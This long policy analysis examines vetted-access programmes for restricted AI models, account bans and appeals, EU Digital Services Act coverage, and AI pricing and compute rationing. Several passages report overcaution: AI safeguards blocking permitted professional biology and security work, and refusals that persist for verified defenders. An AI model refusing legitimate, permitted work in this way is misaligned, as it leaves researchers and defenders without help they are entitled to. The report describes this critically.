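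Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. In April, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero data retention could not join the programme. Those with an exemption can now use it for internal work. Anthropic also plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Automated monitoring will continue, but the data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's staff will normally review anything suspicious. This should work well against a rogue employee, but less well if the customer itself is misusing the model.

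The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer, and Anthropic has disclosed less about how it works. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists to its Opus models because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. It had enrolled the first few participants in a Mythos access programme developed with the US government. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply, but its announcements do not explain what evidence applicants need or how long a decision takes.

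OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company and satisfy it that their biosafety and security are adequate. OpenAI's terms for biology access also require an institution to have authorised the research. This makes sensible use of existing checks, since universities have committees to review dangerous experiments, but it gives independent biologists no obvious way to get access.

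### Who bears the costs

Independent security researchers are in a slightly better position because they can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but a freelancer who is paid to break into clients' systems needs the higher tiers. A one-person firm might qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has recently been credited with finding a flaw. Without that credit, it can't qualify, because a firm must then be at least a year old and have two certified testers.

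Access also depends on nationality and location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and cannot make exceptions for people whose accounts are ineligible. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A European operator of interbank payment systems applying for this tier would therefore have to pass a review involving the US government, and would presumably have to reveal which systems it planned to test. The tier covers very dangerous work, and American officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic does not. But the arrangement also gives the US government a say in how other countries test their infrastructure.

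People who pass an identity check still give up some privacy. Persona holds their identity documents and selfies, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic can look at them, for instance when someone appeals, but says it does not use them to train models and shares them with outsiders only where the law requires. TechRadar reported that some Claude users still feared other uses of their data. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor objected in the thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that Persona could pass personal data to service providers with which users had no agreement. Security researchers have more reason to worry than most, because some work under pseudonyms and a list of people who ask for exploits would interest criminals and spies.

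The checks can also go wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer described how OpenAI's organisation check compared a Taiwanese ID in Chinese with an account name in English, found a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its own verification process and withdrew Daybreak Blue access from the individuals affected. It apologised and let them reapply, without promising to restore their access. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak check. By November some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

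Both companies warn that safeguards may still block permitted work after a user is approved. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking interrupt users of its programming tool about 60% less often than Fable 5's did, but it does not give the original rate. No published study appears to measure how many legitimate applicants these programmes reject, how many people never apply, or how much work these people lose.

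Security firms also face a commercial limit. OpenAI forbids them to use ordinary Daybreak access for their customers and directs them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves each outside service individually and does not yet accept products in which customers can write their own prompts. The rule has a good safety reason, because without it an unvetted customer could use a restricted model through a vetted firm. But Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 to scan customers' code, and the rule protects that product from some possible competitors.

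### Proposals to require checks by law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing power verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement.

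The draft was aimed at people who rent computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic check people who use their models. Someone who rents computers can train a new model or run an open-weight one with its safeguards removed, and no developer's classifier will screen the requests. Someone who only sends prompts to Claude is already using Anthropic's computers under Anthropic's rules. The two kinds of check would therefore complement each other. The draft applied only to foreigners, but to identify them a provider would have had to ask all its customers where they came from. Anthropic had the same difficulty under the export-control order of June 2026.

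The House's January 2026 bill on remote access could bring back a similar requirement, because a provider could hardly obey a licence rule without identifying its customers. After the export controls ended, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, and for a lasting, transparent process that would give defenders certainty about access. It did not propose specific customer checks.

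Banking rules are the obvious model for a law on these checks. A blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's extra review for offensive security work with the closer scrutiny that banks give risky customers. The procedures are similar, but American law requires banks to collect at least a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and government examiners check that they do. AI developers write their own criteria, and no examiner checks whether they apply them fairly.

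OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This is a judgement of merit, which banks do not normally make when opening an account, and it is likely to favour well-known organisations. Anthropic's Red Team Access is more like a professional licence than a bank's customer check, because applicants have to show that they are competent at the work.

Banks that fear fines for serving criminals sometimes drop whole groups of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, because checking each one costs more than the business is worth. Copying the banking rules would encourage AI developers to do the same if the law punished them for approving an attacker but never for refusing a defender. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by also requiring reasons for refusals, a deadline for decisions and an independent appeal.

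### Signs of wider or narrower access

Open applications are the clearest sign that a programme is widening. In April Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos, but by November an independent researcher could apply with a passport, a description of their work and an ordinary paid plan. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an early applicant to the Cyber Verification Program who was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. Opening applications is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep Mythos for a chosen few, though Anthropic can still withdraw access.

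Published criteria let applicants judge their chances and let outsiders notice favouritism. Anthropic's criteria for security teams are unusually specific, although meeting them does not guarantee approval. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in April but left itself more discretion than Anthropic did. Willison (2026) noted then that OpenAI's best security tools still required an extra application form, despite its talk of democratising access.

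Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access have been taking longer than the two-week target, which the company attributes to high demand. Assigning too few people to the programme could also cause delays, so a long wait alone is not a reliable sign that access is narrowing. Waiting times that kept growing while the number of approvals stayed flat would be a better sign.

Approval rates would help most, but neither company's guidance gives the number of applicants, approvals or refusals. A single percentage could still mislead, because a programme whose requirements deter people from applying might approve nearly everyone who does. Figures broken down by country, applicant type and tier would show much more, and publishing them would help attackers very little.

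The access that approval gives can change while the number of approved users grows. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that in May 2026 verified defenders got fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. By the end of November, Daybreak Blue approval did not reduce refusals from the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only organisations with Red approval could get those models with fewer refusals.

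OpenAI had a safety reason for this, since it rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, as "Critical". It was also working to reduce refusals on that older model for Blue users, and by 30 November had done so for those in organisations with Red approval. But an independent researcher who had bought a security key and submitted a passport got no more help with hacking from OpenAI's newest models than an unverified customer did.

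## Account bans and the right to appeal

Someone who fails an identity check keeps an ordinary account, but a banned user loses even that, sometimes along with months of saved work. Bans are so common online that a single one is very weak evidence of concentrated control. But a developer that can ban anyone without giving a reason could also ban a critic or a competitor, and outsiders couldn't tell that ban from an ordinary one.

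### What the developers publish

Anthropic counts its bans every six months. The newest figures, in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover January to June 2026. The older ban counts come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal and reversal counts for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that copied them from Anthropic's page.

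| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

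Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason or country, so outsiders can only guess at the cause. Growth in the number of users probably explains some of the increase. Resellers like those the American security agencies described in September may also have contributed, since someone who opens accounts automatically can collect thousands of bans. The 11.4 million accounts therefore probably belonged to far fewer people. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of ban. In August 2025 the page described bans for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, but since January 2026 it has also mentioned the company's terms of service and its rule on supported regions.

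The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, to more than one in ten. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them.

OpenAI mainly publishes case studies of the people it catches, and had done so for two years when its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) came out. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned network that used human operators and a chatbot to pose as a dating agency and trap young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States.

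These reports describe offences in far more detail than Anthropic's totals do. But OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and it is unlikely to include its own mistakes. It does not appear to publish worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates they can work out from Anthropic's figures.

Offenders in the case studies tend to use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. A ban by one developer may therefore only inconvenience a determined group, while an honest customer who relies on one model loses a great deal.

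### Why few reversals do not mean few mistakes

Because most users are honest, even an accurate detector can be wrong about half the people it flags. For example, a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.5% are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

| Invented example | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 5,000 | 4,750 |
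| Innocent | 995,000 | 4,975 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,725 |

If the service bans everyone the detector flags, 51% of its bans are mistaken, even though the detector is right about 99.5% of all accounts. That share depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 5% of the accounts were abusive, the same detector would catch 47,500 abusers and wrongly flag 4,750 legitimate users, so only 9% of the bans would be mistaken. A free service that attracts a lot of automated sign-ups may be closer to the second case.

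Appeals don't reveal which case applies. Suppose 4% of each group appeals in the first case, or 199 innocent users and 190 abusers. Reviewers reject every abuser's appeal, but they restore only one innocent user in five, because most of the innocent users can't tell what they are accused of. The service then grants 40 of 389 appeals, or about 10%. The 4% appeal rate and the 10% grant rate are both close to Anthropic's for early 2026, even though about half of the bans in the example are wrong.

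The same rates would fit a service that hardly ever makes a mistake, provided that nearly everyone it wrongly bans appeals and wins. Anthropic's figures therefore establish little more than a minimum. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the company wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, which is about 0.4% of the total for the period. (This is approximate, since some appeals concern bans from an earlier period, and reviewers may occasionally restore a guilty user out of leniency.)

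Anthropic could estimate the share of bans that are mistaken by having independent reviewers check a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. A few thousand cases would be enough, and publishing the estimate would not expose any user.

### Bans on whole organisations

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic emailed Belo about a breach of the usage policy without identifying the rule, and the company's only recourse was a Google form. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained on X in a post that attracted a lot of attention. Belo regained access after 15 hours, and the ban was apparently a false positive.

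NDTV reported that Belo's staff had meanwhile lost their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other software. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company would have restored the accounts so quickly without the publicity. Other users replied that they had been filling in the same form for months.

A farm-technology company reported a similar experience in the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. Anthropic suspended its team account but left its separate API account running, and sent a renewal bill for it the day before the post. The company's administrators could not view the bill because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had been flagged. Anthropic's side is not public, so the ban may have had a better basis than the company knew.

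The company also objected that one careless or angry employee could get everyone else banned. Large teams are also vulnerable to false positives. The invented detector above has a 0.5% chance of flagging an innocent user. If one flag is enough to ban a whole organisation, a company with 60 innocent users has a 26% chance of losing Claude, assuming the errors are independent. Banning the whole organisation makes sense if the company is a front for a reseller. If it is an established customer, Anthropic could instead suspend the one user and tell the administrator.

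Google has had such disputes too. In a thread on its developer forum, *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, a user reported losing access to three of Google's AI programming tools in early March 2026. The user said they had appealed several times and were still locked out in April. These reports come from the users themselves, and some may have left out what they did before losing access.

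A mistaken ban can also lead an innocent person to break the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids banned users from opening a new account or using an existing one, and anyone else from giving them access. A programmer whose personal account was banned by mistake might therefore put a new employer in breach of the policy by using Claude at work.

### The rule against abusing Claude

A rule that took effect on 12 November 2026 gives Anthropic a new ground for action by forbidding "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company means only extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models remain acceptable.

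Enforcement will rely mainly on Claude's ability to end a conversation. Anthropic gave this ability to two Opus models in August 2025 as part of its work on whether AI systems have welfare to protect (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Anthropic has not published how often Claude uses it.

Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new wording does not mention bans. But the usage policy's general terms, which apply to every rule in it, allow Anthropic to suspend or terminate access even if it only suspects a breach.

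This rule has very little to do with controlling a capability, since hardly anyone needs to be cruel to Claude to get useful work from it. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge whether a user has a purpose. A researcher who spends a week insulting a model to see how it responds may look just like a bully, and would need a working appeal to benefit from the exemption.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

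Users in the European Union have stronger rights against many online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), contains three articles that can help someone who loses an account:

| Article | What the user gets | Which services owe it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A clear and specific statement of reasons | Hosting services, which store content that users provide |
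| 20 | An internal complaint procedure | Online platforms, which store users' content and also spread it to the public |
| 21 | Access to an independent body for settling disputes | Online platforms |

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, *Internal complaint-handling system*, explicitly covers suspended and terminated accounts. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so software cannot make them alone. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that under Article 21, users can choose any settlement body that the EU has certified for their type of dispute. The body's decision does not bind the platform. Both articles generally exempt small companies.

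The duty to give reasons supports the other two rights. The German civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in a complaint about Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that users with too little information can hardly contest a mistaken decision.

The procedures do get results on social media and similar services. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The procedures work less well for account bans. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles such disputes, told Courthouse News that platforms routinely fail to cooperate when users appeal suspensions, often citing "operational limitations" instead of sharing the evidence.

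It is unclear how far these rules cover chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies only to intermediary services, which carry or store what other people provide, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users there, and that the status of ordinary chat is still undecided. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT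 a search engine, not a platform*, explains that classing ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that a model's output is other people's content, and might have protected OpenAI from liability for it.

The choice of label also affects banned users, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms. The new duties for ChatGPT mostly concern large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI might have to consider wrongful bans when it assesses those risks, but that would not give any individual user a hearing.

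A banned user could still argue that a chatbot that stores conversations and uploaded files is a hosting service, so its provider must give reasons for the ban under Article 17. The rights to complain and to go to a settlement body probably apply only to features that publish users' material, such as public links to a conversation. The Act probably gives the least protection to businesses that use a model through an API, since their requests and the model's answers normally stay private. These businesses may also be harmed most by a ban, because their own products can stop working. European data-protection law helps individuals somewhat more, entitling them to a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, to human review of a fully automated decision that seriously affects them.

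### What due process would involve

Due process is the legal term for a fair procedure before or soon after someone loses a right. No AI Lockout demands a real review, a real reason and a way back, which is much the same thing. The table compares six elements of due process with Anthropic's practice, as far as the usage policy, the Belo case and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* show it.

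| Element | What it would mean for a ban | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning first, unless waiting would be dangerous | The policy permits warnings but does not promise them |
| Reasons | The rule and roughly when the user broke it | Belo's email did not identify the rule |
| Evidence | The conversations that led to the ban | Belo received none |
| Human decision | A person confirms the ban | Staff can investigate after an appeal |
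| Appeal | A new reviewer and a deadline | A form, with a reply "as soon as we can" |
| Data export | A copy of the user's saved work | Available on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans |

Suppose human reviewers in the invented example look at all 9,725 flagged accounts, clear nine in ten of the innocent ones and mistakenly clear 5% of the abusers. The share of bans that are wrong would then fall from 51% to about 10%.

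Anthropic could not easily have a person review every ban. It banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes per ban, it would have needed about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours every day. At the same speed, 46 people could have handled all the appeals. Anthropic could reasonably let software ban new accounts that show obvious signs of automation, and have a person review every appeal and any proposed ban on a long-standing or business customer.

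Developers would find evidence the hardest element to provide. Users already know what they wrote, so showing them the conversation that led to a ban reveals little. But if the account belongs to an organisation, sharing that evidence might let an administrator read a colleague's private conversations. Some bans are also based on payment details or links to other accounts, and disclosing these would expose third parties. In those cases, a reviewer from outside the developer could see the evidence and tell the user only the conclusion.

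### Whether reasons help attackers

The usual argument for vague ban notices is that detailed ones help offenders avoid the next ban. A fraudster with a hundred accounts, for example, could change one habit at a time and learn from the explanation for each ban. Anthropic made a similar argument in June for hiding the limit in Fable 5.

Some evidence suggests that offenders learn this way. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had seen offenders removing the better-known signs of AI use from their material. Someone who learned which signs a detector looks for could presumably remove those too.

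This justifies keeping the detector's methods secret, but it is a poor reason for not telling users which rule they are suspected of breaking. If Anthropic tells a company that it banned an account for suspected fraud, a real fraudster learns almost nothing, while an innocent customer can send invoices and company records to show that its business is legitimate. Anthropic already gives API developers a reason when Fable refuses a request, even though attackers could learn from those reasons too. In the few cases where naming the rule would help an attacker, such as those involving state-backed hacking groups, the AI company could withhold it and have an independent reviewer confirm the decision.

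### When a ban bears on political control

Neither Belo nor the farm-technology company seems to have been a critic or competitor of Anthropic, and an oversensitive detector is enough to explain both bans. The eightfold rise in bans is also very weak evidence of control, because a wave of automated sign-ups would produce the same figures.

Selective enforcement would be stronger evidence of concentrated control. Anthropic's usage policy is broad enough to make this a realistic worry. It prohibits plagiarism, trivialising graphic violence, and amplifying conspiratorial narratives about a group or person. A developer that wanted to ban a troublesome journalist could probably find a breach in the journalist's history. The ban would be suspicious if other people had done the same and kept their accounts, but only the developer has the records to check. Outsiders would have to look for patterns,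 such as bans soon after public criticism, or one party's campaign losing access for a tactic the other party uses freely.

Developers can ban competitors openly, as Anthropic did with OpenAI in 2025. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms also bars individuals from using its services to develop competing products. A ban on these grounds is evidence of commercial self-interest, but the competitor at least knows the reason.

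Governments can also ask for a ban. Anthropic removed a South Korean company from Project Glasswing when American officials asked it to. Anthropic reports government requests for users' data, but its ban figures do not show how many bans officials requested. Adding that number would make political pressure easier to notice, and an individual suspect would learn very little from a six-month total.

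A ban gives a developer much more power over someone who has no other supplier. A person banned from Claude can usually turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model that is a few months behind. That would change if developers began to honour each other's bans. The American security agencies have already urged them to share information about accounts they suspect of distillation, which is sensible against a large reseller. But if one developer wrongly flagged a company and the others acted on that information, the company could lose access to every leading closed model.

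## Prices, quotas and scarce computing power

Approved customers who follow the rules may still find the best model too expensive, or use up a week's allowance in two days. A company could use high prices and tight limits to restrict who can use a capability, but a company with too few chips to meet demand would also impose them.

### Three kinds of price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same thing when the cost of serving them does not explain the difference. Economists usually divide it into three degrees, as Arthur Pigou did in 1920, and AI companies practise something close to each.

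In first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. No seller knows enough to do this perfectly, but negotiated contracts approximate it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic increasingly offers business customers a lower price per token if they commit to a minimum spend over several years and give up the right to cancel. Part of that discount pays for predictable revenue, which Anthropic needs because it has promised to pay for computing power years ahead while most of its customers can leave at short notice.

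In second-degree price discrimination, a seller offers everyone the same set of options and buyers choose among them. Claude's Pro subscription costs $20 a month, and the Max plans cost $100 or $200 and come with larger usage allowances. Anthropic also halves its API prices for batches of requests that can wait.

Third-degree price discrimination sets different prices for different groups, as with student discounts. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a cheap plan called ChatGPT Go only in India, for 399 rupees a month (under $5). Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) has a possible example based on customer type, with Opus 5 costing 20% more on Amazon's separate cloud for government work than on its ordinary one. But a separate, more secure cloud may well cost more to run, in which case the higher price isn't price discrimination.

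Price discrimination often widens access, because it lets a student in Delhi pay less than a bank in New York. The relevant test is whether a price recovers costs or keeps people out, and the markup on a single request is a poor guide to that. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so customers paid nearly $7 for every dollar spent on serving them. But that revenue also had to cover research, training and staff. Anthropic's second-quarter profit was $974 million, about 8% of that quarter's revenue, so its prices were unlikely to be far above total costs.

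### What Mythos has cost

API customers pay separately for the tokens they send and the tokens the model writes. The table shows what a job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost on each version of Mythos at Anthropic's published prices.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job | Who could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
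| Mythos Preview | 7 April | $25 | $125 | $500 | Glasswing members |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | $10 | $50 | $200 | Glasswing members |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $200 | A small set of vetted organisations |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $160 | Applicants who pass Anthropic's checks |

The price of Mythos fell by 68% in seven months, but at the end of that period the public still could not buy it. The largest price cut came in June, when only Glasswing members had access. Access widened most in the autumn, after Anthropic let security teams apply, but the price fell by only a fifth during that time.

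Anthropic does not charge extra for its restricted Mythos models either. On its August price list, Mythos 5 and 5.1 cost the same as their public Fable counterparts, and CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, reports that the 5.2 versions also share a price. A security team without approval cannot get Mythos by offering to pay more, so the restriction does not show up in the price.

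The $500 figure probably overstates what early members paid, because Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits. At the Preview price, those credits would have covered 200,000 such jobs, so some members may have paid nothing for months.

The later, lower prices per token do not always make a task cheaper. According to CloudZero, independent tests found that Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting cost roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1. Since its price per token was 20% lower, it must have used about two and a half times as many tokens. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so its hardest jobs may also have become more expensive. Other changes help customers who run agents for hours. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that with version 5.1 Anthropic cut by 75% the price of rereading material the model has already processed. Rereading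 100 million stored tokens now costs $25 instead of $100.

### How developers ration their best public models

A flat monthly fee gives customers no reason to economise. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it mentioned someone on a $200 plan who had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of Claude (quoted in Willison, 2025).

By April 2026 all three leading American developers had rationed use of their models. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic was metering use between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. OpenAI had set daily limits on its Plus plan to prevent very long sessions and added a $100 plan below its $200 one. Google had limited free use of Gemini 3 after demand surged the previous November.

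Fable 5 put more strain on this system than any earlier Claude model. At its launch Anthropic expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, so it included the model in paid subscriptions for only two weeks. It planned to charge by the token from 23 June and to restore Fable to the plans once it had enough capacity. The export-control order interrupted this, and Anthropic then postponed the change more than once. Individual subscribers got the following:

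| Period in 2026 | Pro, $20 a month | Max, $100 or $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Included | Included |
| 12 June to 1 July | Unavailable under the export-control order | Unavailable under the export-control order |
| 1 to 19 July | Up to half the weekly allowance | Up to half the weekly allowance |
| Since 20 July | Usage credits, bought separately | Up to half the weekly allowance |

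Max subscribers also lost a temporary bonus on 20 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* calculates that this cut regular limits by a third, so half of the allowance covered a third less Fable use than the day before. Pro subscribers got a single $100 credit, enough for half of the $200 job in the earlier table.

The same division applies to Fable 5.2, apart from some temporary launch offers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that the free plan does not include Fable and that Fable uses up an allowance faster than other Claude models. A Pro subscriber who wants the best public model can still buy it by the token, but at $160 the sample job costs as much as eight months of the subscription. That price is a real barrier for a student or a volunteer programmer, but anyone in a supported country with a credit card can buy access,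 which is not true of Mythos.

Developers also charge more for faster service. According to Anthropic's product page, a fast mode for Mythos 5.2 costs twice the normal price, and OpenAI began selling priority processing to API customers in 2025. Charging for priority is a sensible way to share out scarce chips, but it favours the customers with the most money, whose work is not always the most urgent.

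### Whether the shortage is real

Developers usually attribute limits like these to a shortage of computing power. In April Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry" and that its infrastructure was stretched, particularly at peak hours. A company rationing access for some other reason would probably say much the same, so its spending is better evidence than its explanation.

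Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing. Companies seldom give up a profit to rent capacity they don't need, so the spending suggests that Anthropic was short of computing power.

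A shortage is also plausible. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), and Anthropic's customers multiplied. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

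The limits are also consistent with a shortage because they are stricter during the day than at night. A developer that wanted to keep a capability from the public would have no reason to vary its limits by time of day.

The shortage is real, but Anthropic decides how to divide the computing power it has. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Kahn gives a research figure of $9.7 billion, which is more than Downing's total, so the two must be counting different things, but they agree that customers got the smaller share. Anthropic could have given customers much more generous access to Fable 5 by training less.

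A developer has ordinary reasons not to give customers all its computing power. If it stopped training, it would have nothing competitive to sell within a year. But the argument about exclusive access is largely about what a company does with its own models on its own computers. A shortage explains why there is a limit, but not how much the company keeps for itself. It also doesn't explain how much is set aside for governments. American officials worried in April that a larger Glasswing would leave less capacity for the NSA.

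Anthropic's change of plan in July also suggests that it had some choice. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, with similar performance to Fable 5 at a third of the cost, by The Decoder's estimate. By 18 July, Anthropic had agreed to keep Fable 5 permanently in its Max plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks the competition made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up the chips.

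New capacity may have arrived that month, and Anthropic let its general limits fall at the same time, as a company short of chips would. Still, a competitor's launch seems to have given subscribers more use of the best model than they would otherwise have had, which is reassuring as long as there are competitors.

### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

The price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and it cost 60% less after 63 days. Opus 5, which followed Fable 5, costs half as much per token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, finds that Opus 5 addresses many of the complaints about Fable 5, including its price and its absence from most subscriptions, though Fable 5 remains better at recalling facts and makes things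 up less often.

New products have also become available on cheaper plans. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers on more expensive plans, and opened them to those paying $20 a month about three months later, on 2 December. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to keep the agents for a small group.

But the best available model can become more expensive while less capable models get cheaper. Until June, Anthropic's best public model was Opus 4.8, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost twice as much for both, and even after November's price cut, Fable 5.2 costs 60% more than Opus 4.8. The higher price is hardest on small security teams, which most need the newest model and have little money to pay for it.

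### Which prices would be a warning sign

A high price would be most worrying if the developer also had spare capacity. If a developer had idle chips, faced no close competitor and still priced its best model far above its costs, a shortage could not explain the price. The motive could be ordinary monopoly profit, so this pattern alone would not show that the developer wanted power as well as profit. The pattern would be more suspicious if the developer also refused buyers who offered the full price, or quoted competitors and critics a much higher one.

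A minimum purchase can exclude people even when the price per token is low. Suppose a developer sold a model at Mythos 5.2's prices but required every customer to spend $1 million a year. A small security firm that needed only 50 of the sample jobs, which would cost $8,000 at those prices, would have to pay 125 times that amount or go without. Some minimum may be reasonable to cover the cost of vetting and supporting a customer, but for a firm like this that cost is far less than $1 million.

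Limits on public use would also be stronger evidence of concentrated control if they tightened while the developer kept a growing share of its computing power for its own use. Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders a first figure for that share, but one figure cannot show whether it is rising.

So far, the public evidence mostly points away from narrowing access. Anthropic has cut the price of its best models, and OpenAI has undercut them. But published prices don't always show what customers pay. Anthropic offers negotiated discounts to business customers who pay by use, and this group provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Its price list also excludes promotions, and credits like those for Glasswing can reduce the real price to zero.

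Some deals would be hard to value even for someone who had read the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and customers, so Anthropic could favour one of them by charging it less for Claude or paying it more for chips. A developer's own staff use its models without paying any published price. Two customers could therefore see the same list price while one paid half of it and the other could not get a contract.

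Developers could fill some of these gaps by using quarterly financial reports to disclose how they divide computing power between customers and their own work, and the range of discounts they give. Outsiders could then check for most of these patterns without seeing individual contracts.

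## Restricted access in earlier technologies: GPS, encryption and satellite images

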